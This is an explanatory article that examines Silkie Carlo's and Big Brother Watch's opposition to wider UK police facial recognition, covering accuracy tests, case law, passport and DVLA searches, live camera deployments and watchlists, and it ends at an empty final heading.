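# Silkie Carlo's opposition to the expansion of police facial recognition in the UK, 2023–2025

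## Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch and how police facial recognition works

Silkie Carlo is a British civil liberties campaigner and the director of Big Brother Watch, a London group that opposes what it regards as excessive surveillance. Much of her work concerns police use of facial recognition, software that estimates how alike two faces are. Between 2023 and 2025, she opposed plans by Conservative and then Labour ministers to let the police use it far more widely, both to search passport and other official photographs for a suspect's face and to scan people in the street from vans and fixed cameras. The strength of her objections depends partly on how the technology works, because searching millions of stored photographs goes wrong in different ways from scanning people on a high street.

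Carlo came to police facial recognition through surveillance law. At the human rights organisation Liberty, she ran work on technology and, according to the Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Silkie Carlo*, began a legal challenge to the Investigatory Powers Act, the 2016 law on state interception of communications. She had also worked for the official defence fund of Edward Snowden, the American contractor who exposed mass surveillance programmes in 2013. Big Brother Watch (2017) announced her appointment that December, and she started in January 2018. Rebecca Vincent was interim director for part of 2025, so Vincent made some of the group's statements that year.

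Carlo has monitored the use of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) since the beginning and has gone to deployments to do so, according to the High Court judgment in her case against the force, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The Met first used the technology in 2016 and made it fully operational in January 2020. An observer at a deployment can see how officers treat the people they stop, but needs police records to learn who was on the watchlist and how many wanted people the software missed.

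Big Brother Watch's *Our team* lists seven staff, including a head of research who works from public records and transparency requests, and describes Carlo's methods as parliamentary lobbying, litigation, investigations and public campaigns. Lord Strasburger, who sat in Parliament as a Liberal Democrat, chairs the cross-party board, which includes the Conservative MP Sir David Davis. According to the dated list in Big Brother Watch's *Media*, the group published a report in May 2018 that called police facial recognition "dangerous and inaccurate", and began a legal challenge to the Met that July. In August 2019 it published an article arguing for a ban and against regulation, which the headline described as a "life raft" for the technology. The next month it joined MPs and 25 rights groups in calling for an "urgent stop". The group's opposition was therefore settled well before ministers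 made the proposals of 2023.

### Three police uses

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) distinguishes three uses.

In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software immediately compares them with a watchlist, a set of photographs that police load for each deployment of people they are looking for. Ten forces in England and Wales had used it by December 2025, and POST, Parliament's science and technology office, put the number at 13 in March 2026.

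In retrospective facial recognition, police take a stored image, such as a CCTV still or a frame from someone's phone, and search a database for the same face. The database usually contains custody images, the photographs police take of people they arrest. Forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records.

Operator-initiated facial recognition lets an officer run a similar search on a phone. The officer photographs someone in the street and checks the picture against custody images on the spot, mainly when the person cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent Police use it, and the Met has been trialling it.

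Live and retrospective facial recognition affect the privacy of different people. A live camera scans the face of everyone who walks past, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police, and compares each face with a fairly short watchlist. A retrospective search compares one unknown face with a database, so the uninvolved people it affects are those in the database. Adding passport photographs to that database therefore subjects passport holders to these searches, even if the software stays the same.

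### From photograph to alert

The Met's live system works as follows, on the account that Holgate and Farbey took from the force's policy and that neither side disputed.

Before a deployment, the software converts the facial features in each watchlist photograph into a set of numbers called a template. The cameras then film a "zone of recognition", the area in which they can capture a usable image of a face. The software makes a template of each face in the zone, compares it with the watchlist templates and produces a similarity score. The score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability, so 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that two pictures show the same person. If the score exceeds a preset similarity threshold, the system sends an alert. Trained officers then look at the two pictures, judge whether the match is credible and decide whether to approach the person.

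The BBC correspondent Sonja Jessup let the police add her photograph to the system as a demonstration. In *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, she described how officers' handsets bleeped before she reached the van, with a score of 0.7. The officers told her they treat anything under 0.64 as unreliable.

If a face triggers no alert, the software automatically discards its template immediately, and the operator's screen shows the face blurred. Ministers and police often say that the system deletes unmatched faces immediately, but the Met's policy allows up to 31 days for deleting the video footage, with some exceptions. The policy allows 24 hours for deleting the watchlist.

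A retrospective search uses the same kind of template and score, but in the software that the Met and South Wales Police use, it has no threshold. The operator asks for a set number of candidates and gets that many, in order of similarity, whether or not the person in the picture is in the database. Somebody then has to look through the list and reject anyone who isn't that person.

### The 2023 tests

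The most detailed public evidence on this software comes from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which tested the system that the Met and South Wales Police bought from the Japanese company NEC. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results. In July and August 2022, recruits wearing numbered badges walked through the crowds at four live deployments in London and one in Cardiff, which gave the researchers video of about 4,000 passes by people whose identity they knew. They later ran the video against their own lists, which included about 178,000 custody images balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups.

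At its default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. For people not on the list, 12 of roughly 4,000 passes produced a false match, or 0.3%. The test list held 178,000 faces, more than any police watchlist, so Mansfield scaled the rate down in proportion. For a watchlist of 10,000, 0.3% × 10,000 ÷ 178,000 gives about 0.017%, or 1 passer-by in 6,000. For a watchlist of 1,000, it is about 1 in 60,000. Proportional scaling is reasonable, since every extra photograph adds another chance of a lookalike. But both figures are estimates based on only 12 false matches, and nobody counted false alerts across a crowd of 60,000.

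If 30,000 people walk past in a day, one would expect five false alerts with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, and one every two days with 1,000 faces. If ten people on the longer list are in the crowd and the software finds nine of them, five of the day's 14 alerts are wrong. That is more than a third, although the false alert rate per face scanned is still 0.017%. Both figures are correct, but the rate per face scanned describes the risk to a passer-by, while the share of alerts that are wrong shows how far an officer should trust an alert. It is worth checking which figure a police force or a campaigner is quoting.

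The threshold matters at least as much as the length of the list. The table gives Mansfield's results with the face-detection settings held constant, so the 0.60 row shows 85% rather than the 89% the team reached after adjusting them.

| Threshold | People on the watchlist recognised | False matches, 178,000 images | Estimate for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
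| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | none | under 0.004% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 removed the false matches but also lost six recognitions in every hundred. The Met made that change in July 2024, according to its annual report, as quoted in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. So the figures of 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 60,000 describe a setting that the Met no longer uses. Its watchlists have also grown. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists deployments from January to early September, all at 0.64 and mostly against 17,000 to 18,700 images. The longer list increases false alerts while the stricter threshold reduces them, and a test with no false matches in 4,000 passes can only set an upper limit on the resulting rate. Even the older figures were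 well inside the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the College of Policing, which writes national police guidance, expects forces to meet in most conditions.

At low thresholds, the software's errors fell disproportionately on Black recruits. At 0.56 it falsely matched 33 recruits, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White, although Black recruits made only 29% of the passes and White recruits 45%. At 0.60 it falsely matched seven people, four Asian and three Black. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at that threshold and recommended that forces stay at 0.6 or above. But a significance test on only seven people would detect only a very large imbalance, so the result is weak evidence that false matches at 0.60 are spread evenly across ethnic groups.

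When the tests came out in April 2023, Madeleine Stone, then Big Brother Watch's legal and policy officer, said they confirmed significant race and sex biases, but acknowledged that police could choose settings to reduce them (Big Brother Watch, 2023). The results support her claim about race at the lower thresholds, but not her claim about sex. At 0.56 the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men, and the gap between the sexes in correct recognition was not significant either. Her point about settings is stronger, because police choose the threshold themselves. In late 2024 the Labour MP Dawn Butler noted that they could lower it without judicial oversight, Biometric Update reported.

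In every retrospective and operator-initiated search, the software ranked the right person first out of 178,400 images. However, everyone the researchers searched for was in the database, and they used photographs taken for the study, not crime-scene footage. The result therefore gives no assurance about searches for a suspect who is missing from the database, which return a list of strangers. The scores also did not completely separate correct matches from incorrect ones. Excluding a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653, and the correct photograph scored lower than that in 13 of about 4,000 searches. The Police National Database is also more than 90 times the size of the test database, so it could contain many more lookalikes.

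### The law and the Bridges ruling

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. The Home Office calls the legal basis a "patchwork" of common law, data protection, equality and human rights law. It concedes that someone in Croydon would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's paperwork to understand the cameras on their high street. By contrast, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets out when police may take, keep and use fingerprints and DNA.

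Common law, which judges have built up case by case, allows police to make reasonable use of photographs to prevent and detect crime. Police need a statute for physically intrusive methods such as taking a DNA swab, but in 2019 judges held that live facial recognition is not intrusive in that sense and so does not need one.

They held this in the case of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who challenged South Wales Police. He relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". The Divisional Court, which heard the case first, accepted that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the software discards the data within moments, because the scan extracts unique biometric information, which an ordinary photograph does not. But it found the rules adequate. In 2020 the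 Court of Appeal found them inadequate. Such rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and the appeal judges found two faults, which Holgate and Farbey summarise as the "who question" and the "where question". South Wales Police could put "other persons where intelligence is required" on a watchlist, a category that left the choice to individual officers, and the force had no criteria for where the cameras could go.

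Campaigners won only a limited victory in *Bridges*. The Court of Appeal did not hold that live facial recognition needs its own Act, and it accepted that a force's local policies can supply the necessary rules. It also found the effect on Bridges himself negligible, and held that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. This reasoning is a problem for those who object to live facial recognition as mass surveillance, because their objection depends on how many people are scanned. The main issue in Carlo's own case, which the High Court decided in April 2026, was whether the Met's rewritten policy set sufficient rules on who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used.

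### Government proposals, 2023 to 2025

- October 2023: Chris Philp, the Conservative policing minister, proposed that police search passport photographs for the faces of suspects.
- April 2024: Rishi Sunak's government, with James Cleverly as Home Secretary, announced money for vans with live facial recognition cameras as part of a drive against shoplifting.
- August 2024: Keir Starmer, prime minister since Labour's election victory in July, responded to that summer's riots with a promise of wider use, which Mureithi and Rizvi (2024), in *Live facial recognition used by Met police is ineffective, says monitoring group*, set against critics' concerns about transparency.
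- August 2025: The Home Office under Yvette Cooper extended live facial recognition to seven more forces, a step that Jaffer, in *Concerns raised over Met’s decision to double use of facial recognition technology*, reported alongside the Met's own plans to expand.
- 4 December 2025: Sarah Jones, the Labour policing minister, opened a ten-week consultation on a dedicated legal framework, including the conditions under which police might search other government databases.

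## Police searches of passport, immigration and driving licence photographs

At a fringe event of the Conservative Party conference in early October 2023, Chris Philp said he would ask police to search passport photographs for suspects, "not just for shoplifting, but for crime generally". Computer Weekly's *Policing minister wants to use UK passport data in facial recognition* described a two-stage plan. Forces would immediately start searching the Police National Database, the passport database and other official collections separately. Within two years, the Home Office would try to build a platform that let an officer search them all by pressing one button. The Record's *UK passport database to be used to identify suspects from CCTV footage* reported that Philp wanted the platform to include the immigration and asylum system, which holds photographs of foreign nationals.

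Retailers had been complaining that police failed to respond to thefts and attacks on staff. Nobody identified a suspect in more than 54% of the shoplifting offences reported the previous year. Passport photographs might help police identify thieves they have never arrested and so have no custody images of, since just over 86% of people held a passport at the 2021 census.

Philp saw no legal restriction on such searches, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates and conservatives unhappy with passport face-match idea*. Over the following months, he told MPs that the Data Protection Act 2018 already lets police obtain driving licence records for law enforcement, an argument that would seem to cover passport records too. He then wrote in a letter to the Labour MP Jess Phillips that police use facial recognition under their common law powers to prevent and detect crime (Philp, 2024,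 *Criminal Justice Bill*). These powers plainly support a request for one named person's photograph, but his critics dispute that they also support routine searches through everyone's.

Later that October, Philp wrote to chief constables in the Home Office's *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches*. He set a target of doubling searches of the Police National Database to more than 200,000 by May 2024, and encouraged routine use for every kind of crime. He did not mention passports, but he promised £17.5 million for a system that could eventually search every image database open to the police. Forces have since passed the target. In December 2025 the Home Office reported 25,000 searches a month, equivalent to 300,000 a year. The one-button platform was not in use by then, more than two years after the speech, and officers still had to ask Home Office staff to search passport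 photographs.

### The searches already under way

Police had been searching passport photographs since at least 2019. *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*, by Wilding and Hymas, was a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Telegraph in January 2024. They used a freedom of information request to count 391 searches over five years. More than 300 took place in the first nine months of 2023, so the increase began before Philp's speech. More than two-thirds of the territorial forces in England, Wales and Scotland made at least one search that year, and the Met accounted for almost a third of the total.

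The police chiefs' national body told the reporters that forces sent requests to the Passport Office, which authorised searches case by case. The Home Office said it allowed searches only for the most serious offences. Philp's plan would therefore have extended them to ordinary crime and, once the platform was ready, removed the official who could refuse.

Big Brother Watch obtained further figures and published them with the campaign group Privacy International in August 2025. Privacy International's *Revealed* reports that 31 forces together made two passport searches in 2020, 417 in 2023 and 377 between January and October 2024. Searches of immigration photographs rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024, with 34 more by mid-May 2025. The campaigners described the numbers as "skyrocketing", which fits the earlier years better than the later ones. Passport searches averaged about 35 a month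 in 2023 and 38 in 2024, while immigration searches fell from 8.5 a month in 2024 to between seven and eight in early 2025.

The totals are also small compared with the number of custody image searches. Police now make about 800 of these searches on an average day, roughly twice the number of passport searches in the whole of 2023.

### Consent and the "police lineup"

Carlo replied to Philp on 2 October 2023 in a statement from Big Brother Watch (2023). She called the plan "Orwellian" and said that passport holders had not consented, that the plan would put them all in "secret police lineups", that the technology was "highly inaccurate", and that Philp was ignoring the real reasons for shoplifting.

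Carlo was right that people had not consented. More than 45 million had supplied a photograph in order to travel and could not object to a new use. Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales, also pointed out that the state had required these pictures as a condition of travelling or driving. But police do not generally need consent to use personal data in an investigation, so its absence does not make a search unlawful. The authority has to come from somewhere else, ideally from rules that Parliament has debated. The public also seems less hostile than Carlo's language would suggest. The Home Office's consultation quotes a survey by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, in which 68% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photographs and 72% with searches of immigration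 records.

Her "lineup" objection depends on how many people's photographs police search rather than how many searches they make. The passport database holds over 58 million searchable photographs and the immigration database about 92 million, which together give the campaigners' figure of 150 million. That is more than twice the UK population, so it cannot be a count of residents. One passport search can compare an unknown face with all 58 million photographs, so the 417 searches in 2023 could have involved about 24 billion comparisons, although police were looking for at most a few hundred people.

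The low number of searches therefore does not resolve Carlo's objection. If it is wrong to treat every passport holder as a possible match, even one search is wrong. It is harder for her to establish how much weight to give an intrusion that almost nobody notices. The *Bridges* appeal judges gave little weight to a single live scan, however large the crowd, and a search arguably affects a passport holder even less if the software rejects their picture. But a passport holder is in the position of someone on the watchlist, not of a passer-by, and can become a suspect as a result of the search. Passers-by can also avoid a signposted camera.

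Sampson made the narrower objection that there was a significant risk of disproportionality if the state "routinely" ran every photograph against every suspected crime. This is a strong argument against Philp's plan, but a much weaker one against a few hundred authorised searches a year.

By August 2025 Carlo was saying that the government had "secretly turned" passport photographs into mugshots "to build a giant, Orwellian police database", in Big Brother Watch's *Police searching passport photos with “Orwellian” facial recognition* (2025). "Secretly" is fair, since neither government had announced the searches to Parliament, but "police database" is misleading because the photographs stay with the Home Office, whose staff run the search. Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure* reported the Home Office's reply that forces must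 request access first.

### The case for searching

Philp gave his best examples in a January 2024 debate on driving licence records, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2024). After a murder in a Coventry nightclub, the only evidence was a dark photograph taken inside. Police ran it through the Police National Database, got a name and address, and found the man there with the victim's blood on his clothes. In another case, South Wales Police used CCTV footage, some of it from a bus, to identify Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman. He received a life sentence in 2021.

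Police found both men among custody images, so neither case shows that they needed passport photographs. Philp argued that police would have needed those photographs if the men had never been arrested. This is a good argument for serious crime, where a failed search may leave a dangerous person free. Philp accepted that regulations could set a threshold allowing searches for murder and rape but not for a parking ticket, though he had included no such limit in his conference speech.

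Supporters also point to the human check of each result. This check reduces the harm from software errors but does not remove it, because the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect. Big Brother Watch's *The Conservatives forget civil liberties* cites a young man whom police held for almost ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited.

On shoplifting, Carlo said that Philp should "concentrate on fixing broken policing". Identifying a thief does not address why people steal, and it achieves little if no officer follows it up, which was the retailers' complaint. But an objection about shoplifting does not apply to murder or rape. The Home Office later denied that police were searching passport photographs for the minor offences Philp had mentioned, so this part of her reply applies to his plan and not to the searches that took place.

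### Accuracy and bias

Whether the technology is "highly inaccurate" depends partly on the software. In December 2025, the government published the results of National Physical Laboratory tests of two systems, and Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* summarised them.

Police search custody images on the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. In tests at the setting police use, the software returned a correct match in more than 99% of searches when the right person was in the database. However, at a match threshold of 0.8, its performance varied by sex, skin colour and age. These differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain them, so the risk of error falls unevenly on the people in the database. Statistical significance does not show how large the differences are.

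The Home Office uses different software, made by Idemia, for its own searches. Across a range of thresholds, the software found the right person every time and produced no false matches for any group. Home Office staff carry out the passport and immigration searches, so they presumably use this system. If so, the bias findings concern custody images, not the searches Carlo attacked.

On these results, "highly inaccurate" is wrong as a general description. Carlo would have had stronger evidence for "biased", at least about the police's own system. However, a perfect test score doesn't guarantee accuracy with blurred CCTV stills or a database of 58 million photographs. One advantage of passport searches is that most adults are in the database, so the person police want is more likely to be there.

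The Home Office's response to the findings of bias was to replace the police software. It said in its consultation that the tests had informed operators' training and its decisions about upgrades. In November 2026 it announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that it had tested a new retrospective algorithm "without bias", which forces could adopt from 2027. This leaves at least a year between the publication of the findings and the replacement of the software, during which officers' training is the main protection.

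### Driving licence photographs

Two successive governments asked Parliament to widen police access to Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) records. Police could already look up drivers automatically for road traffic offences, but had to make a manual request for anything else. A clause in the Conservatives' Criminal Justice Bill of November 2023 would have let ministers write regulations giving automatic access for any policing purpose. The clause did not mention facial recognition.

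On 12 December 2023, Philp told MPs that a clause in the Criminal Justice Bill contained a power to search driving licence records by face, which was "currently quite difficult". The Home Office said that month that the clause did not allow automatic access for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK bill would let police run facial recognition against all drivers licenses*. In January 2024, Philp said that the clause would not itself authorise face searches but that later regulations might, and that this was "certainly a possibility that I have in mind". Cherry (2024), the chair of Parliament's human rights committee, asked Philp in a letter titled *Criminal Justice Bill* why neither the bill nor its supporting documents mentioned this use. The bill fell when Rishi Sunak called the 2024 general election.

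Labour's spokesman in that debate, Alex Norris, had objected that drivers never gave informed consent and that taking their photographs for this purpose was "a form of state coercion", since many people cannot work without driving. He did not force a vote. In February 2025 his party, now in government, put much the same clause into its Crime and Policing Bill. Madeleine Stone, not Carlo, responded for the group, and Big Brother Watch (2025) quotes her accusing ministers of "reheating" an abandoned plan.

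Labour ministers denied any such intention. The policing minister told MPs in April 2025 that police did not match faces against DVLA images and that the clause would not change that. A DVLA spokesperson said the shared data would not include photographs, according to GB News' *New driving law could see millions of motorists' information handed over*. But Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Crime and Policing Bill for Committee Stage* (2025) pointed out that the clause did not bind ministers to this, and that police chiefs had told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that they wanted to search DVLA photographs by face.

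The Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Doocey proposed an amendment to ban such searches. She argued that if the government had no plans for them, it should readily accept a ban. Lord Pannick, a crossbench peer and barrister, replied that ministers would first have to lay regulations before Parliament, and that peers could judge the balance then, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records. But according to Big Brother Watch's briefing, the regulations would follow the negative procedure, under which they stand unless Parliament rejects them, whereas Philp had promised the affirmative procedure, which requires a vote. For the Conservatives, Lord Davies of Gower argued that a ban covering a single database would deprive investigators of useful images and that general rules on biometrics would be better, according to Biometric Update's *UK Lords reject bid to block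 police facial recognition searches*.

Peers rejected the amendment by 123 votes to 40 on 9 March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026), and the bill became law on 29 April. The Act neither authorises nor forbids face searches of driving licence photographs, which leaves the decision to whichever minister writes the regulations.

### The legal letters and the 2026 response

In August 2025, Carlo and Nuno Guerreiro de Sousa of Privacy International announced that they had sent the Home Office and the Met pre-action letters, which normally precede a claim for judicial review. They demanded a moratorium on searches of passport and immigration photographs. They complained that no clear law or public policy governed the searches and that officers did not need reasonable grounds to suspect the person they were trying to identify.

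They relied partly on *S and Marper v UK*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that English police had breached the right to privacy by keeping the DNA of people whose charges were later dropped. Privacy International interprets the ruling as prohibiting a national biometric database without a specific legal framework. The comparison is useful but inexact. In *Marper* the police had no good reason to keep the samples, whereas the Home Office needs passport photographs to issue passports, so the dispute here is over their reuse.

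The Home Office replied to the letters that it was working on a policy, which it had published by December 2025. Home Office staff must be satisfied that a search is in the public interest, likely to work and proportionate, and that police have exhausted less intrusive methods. The purpose must be serious crime, national security or the protection of life. The policy addresses much of the complaint about unpublished rules, but the department that runs the searches also writes the policy and can change it without a vote in Parliament. There is no public sign that the campaigners have since issued a legal claim. Carlo's High Court case against the Met concerned only live cameras.

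The December 2025 consultation reopened the question of direct access by asking whether police should be able to search passport and immigration photographs themselves when their own records fail to identify someone. It also asked which purposes should qualify (serious offences, safeguarding, or identifying someone who is injured, ill or dead) and whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve each request.

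The government responded on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) commits it to a statute with specific powers and obligations for the bodies that use these technologies. The government's public announcement that day did not include a decision on passport, immigration or driving licence searches. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the current biometrics commissioner, welcomed the response but asked what its measures of necessity and proportionality would be. Those measures could confine searches of passport photographs to crimes such as murder or allow them in the shoplifting cases that Philp had in mind. Webster expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet put before Parliament when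 he wrote.

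## Live facial recognition from vans and fixed cameras

According to Wilding and Boffey's *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, police deployed live facial recognition vans at least 256 times in 2024, up from 63 the year before. They scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice the 2023 total. Conservative and Labour ministers both funded more cameras.

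### Mobile units for high streets

On 10 April 2024, Rishi Sunak's government announced £55.5 million for facial recognition over four years as part of a campaign against retail crime. According to *Prime Minister launches retail crime crackdown*, £4 million of this would pay for mobile units to scan town-centre crowds for people "wanted by the police or banned from that location". The units could therefore identify people whom police did not want to arrest. The announcement included no new rules for the units, so forces would use them under existing law and their own policies.

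The same day, Carlo called the plan an "abysmal waste of public money" when police were failing to attend 40% of violent shoplifting incidents (Big Brother Watch, 2024). She also argued that marked cameras would catch only "the lowest hanging fruit", the thieves who walked in front of them. The government responded to complaints about attendance by pointing to a commitment police had made the previous year to prioritise violent thefts from shops. Carlo's point about marked cameras was reasonable at the time, but later results count against it, because many people wanted for serious offences do walk past them.

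On 1 August 2024, after the disorder in Southport, Keir Starmer promised "wider deployment" of facial recognition. Carlo said this surveillance "threatens rather than protects democracy" (Big Brother Watch, 2024). In December 2025 the Home Office put the previous year's spending on facial recognition at £12.6 million, including £2.8 million for live systems such as vans and fixed-camera pilots.

### Cameras on Croydon's lampposts

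The Met first planned fixed cameras for the West End. Wilding and Boffey found that the Met and South Wales Police had bid for £1.6 million from the Home Office to cover the West End and Cardiff's railway station. The Met then scaled back its plan and chose Croydon, in south London, for a trial.

Rebecca Vincent, the interim director of Big Brother Watch, responded for the group when the news came out in March 2025. Big Brother Watch (2025) quotes her warning of an "unprecedented permanent network" and demanding a halt to all live facial recognition until Parliament legislated. Big Brother Watch also recorded that Madeleine Stone, speaking for the group in July, predicted "a chilling and dystopian effect on the high street".

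The Met mounted the cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at the north and south ends of the high street. Officers monitored the footage remotely, which freed the vans for use elsewhere. The same rules applied to these cameras as to vans. The Met's September 2024 policy allows it to scan at a "crime hotspot", an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police command area for crime or for growth in crime. Officers drew up a watchlist no more than 24 hours before each operation and switched the cameras on only when colleagues were in the street.

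The pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert in 24 operations, during which people passed the cameras more than 470,000 times. That rate implies the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months. "Permanent" therefore described the equipment better than the scanning, although the Met can run the installed cameras for longer without adding equipment.

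Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%. The Met gave no figures for a similar area without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. Statewatch's *England* noted that the Met had not released its full evaluation, which it promised to include in its annual report around October 2026. The claim of a single false alert is consistent with the Met's deployment log, which lists one across 12 Croydon operations between January and March.

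### Ten vans for seven forces

On 13 August 2025, the Home Office announced ten vans for Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire, Bedfordshire, Surrey, Sussex, Thames Valley and Hampshire. Yvette Cooper promised a "targeted" approach, according to City AM's *Facial recognition vans rolled out across England in crime crackdown*. The Home Office said that trained officers would check every match and that forces would follow "strict rules" and use the vans only "when there is specific intelligence", according to Biometric Update's *UK rolls out more live facial recognition*. It also promised a dedicated legal framework, but introduced the vans before that framework was in place.

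Vincent again responded for the group, saying the Home Office "must scrap its plans" until "robust legislative safeguards" existed, according to Big Brother Watch. Ministers relied on results from forces that already had the technology. The Met had made 580 arrests in a year, including 52 of sex offenders who had breached their conditions, and South Wales Police had reported no false alerts since August 2019, according to Government Transformation's *Home Office rolls out mobile facial recognition units to target high-harm offenders*.

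"Specific intelligence" could mean, as it does in the Met's policy, a tip that a particular suspect will be in a particular place. The Met lists none of its deployments between January and early September 2026 under that heading. Nearly all were at crime hotspots, and the rest were at events. If the seven forces work in the same way, they will use local crime figures to decide where to send the vans. In January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more vans, enough to give every force in England and Wales at least one.

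### Scanning everyone

In Big Brother Watch's *Landmark legal challenges launched against facial recognition after police and retailer misidentifications* (2024), Carlo said live facial recognition "makes us a nation of suspects" because police check everyone and can make innocent people prove who they are. This is her main objection, and it does not depend on the technology making errors. In December 2025 she said police records showed that "over 7 million innocent people in England and Wales" had been scanned in the past year.

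Carlo's figure of seven million is about right for scans, but not for people. Beneath her statement, Big Brother Watch listed rounded totals for seven forces, from 3.51 million for the Met and 1.84 million for South Wales down to 22,000 for Surrey, which add up to 6.998 million. The counts ended on dates ranging from 26 August for Essex to 2 December for Surrey and Sussex, and a full year's figures for Essex might well have taken the total past 7 million. But someone who passes a van on ten days is counted ten times, so the number of people must be lower, and nobody knows by how much. The Met makes the same mistake when it says that 470,000 "people" walked past two sites on one high street over 24 operations.

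The Met replies that a scan has almost no effect on an innocent passer-by, because the software immediately discards the template of an unmatched face. It also cites public support. The Home Office's *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics* reports that 88% of people think it at least sometimes acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to find suspects. That figure would include people who accept it only for finding terrorists, so it doesn't measure how much scanning the public wants.

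The number of scans per arrest varies widely. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives the force's total for the year to September 2025. The Essex figures come from a Guardian report that Statewatch quotes, and the Cardiff figures come from Vincent.

| Police use | Faces scanned | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
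| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 |
| Cardiff, a Six Nations rugby match | over 160,000 | 0 | no arrests |

Statewatch also reports only 44 arrests in London from 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026. That must be a mistake, since the Met's log lists more than 100 arrests in January alone.

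The Croydon cameras led to the arrest of a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, and more than 1,000 of the Met's first 1,400 or so arrests using live facial recognition resulted in a charge or caution. Police would have found some of these people anyway, but the results are substantial evidence in favour of the cameras for anyone who thinks police should weigh privacy against results. This evidence does little to counter Carlo's objection that it is wrong to check people without any reason to suspect them.

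When Sarah Jones opened the government's consultation on 4 December 2025, she called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". Carlo agreed that it was powerful, but replied that "we would never accept DNA checkpoints across our high streets". Jones was comparing how well the two technologies catch criminals, while Carlo was comparing how police would collect the data. Carlo's reply is a good answer to any suggestion that usefulness alone justifies facial recognition, because DNA checkpoints would also catch criminals.

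Comparing live facial recognition to a DNA checkpoint overstates how intrusive it is. A checkpoint would need a physical sample from everybody, and the *Bridges* appeal judges placed live facial recognition somewhere between storing photographs and keeping DNA. But because a camera needs no sample, police can scan 40,000 people in an afternoon, which they could never do with swabs.

### Who is on the watchlist

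Carlo also said in December 2025 that watchlists went far beyond "wanted criminals" and could include victims and "vulnerable" people. The Met's policy, as Holgate and Farbey set it out, allows this only where specific intelligence suggests that the person is likely to be near the cameras. Including a victim of serious crime must also be necessary for an investigation or for the victim's safety.

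Court orders are a much more common reason for listing people whom police do not want to arrest. Hotspot watchlists can include people under certain orders and offenders whom the authorities supervise to protect the public. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, while the other 27 were apparently complying. Jasleen Chaggar, a legal and policy officer at Big Brother Watch, objected that most of the people flagged in the Met's annual report were not wanted for arrest (Big Brother Watch, 2025).

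The Met's best answer is the case of David Cheneler. In January 2025 a van in Denmark Hill flagged him as a registered sex offender, and officers found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. He received a two-year sentence. A watchlist limited to wanted people would have missed him, which is a good reason to include some people under court orders, but his case doesn't support including victims.

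Police watchlists also include children. For *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12*, Wilding and Dathan obtained the Met's figures for nine deployments, whose watchlists included an average of 105 under-18s. The force replied that under-18s made up less than 1% of its lists and that a senior officer had to approve their inclusion. South Wales Police had listed six children under 13. The College of Policing warns that the software may produce more false alerts for this age group.

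The watchlists are also very long. Across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the Met's watchlists averaged 15,537 people, and the cameras found about nine of them each time. On 6 January 2026 the force used 16,843 images in Ilford and 16,834 in Harrow, on opposite sides of London, which suggests that the two lists were largely the same, although the force calls every list "bespoke".

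### False alerts and Shaun Thompson's stop

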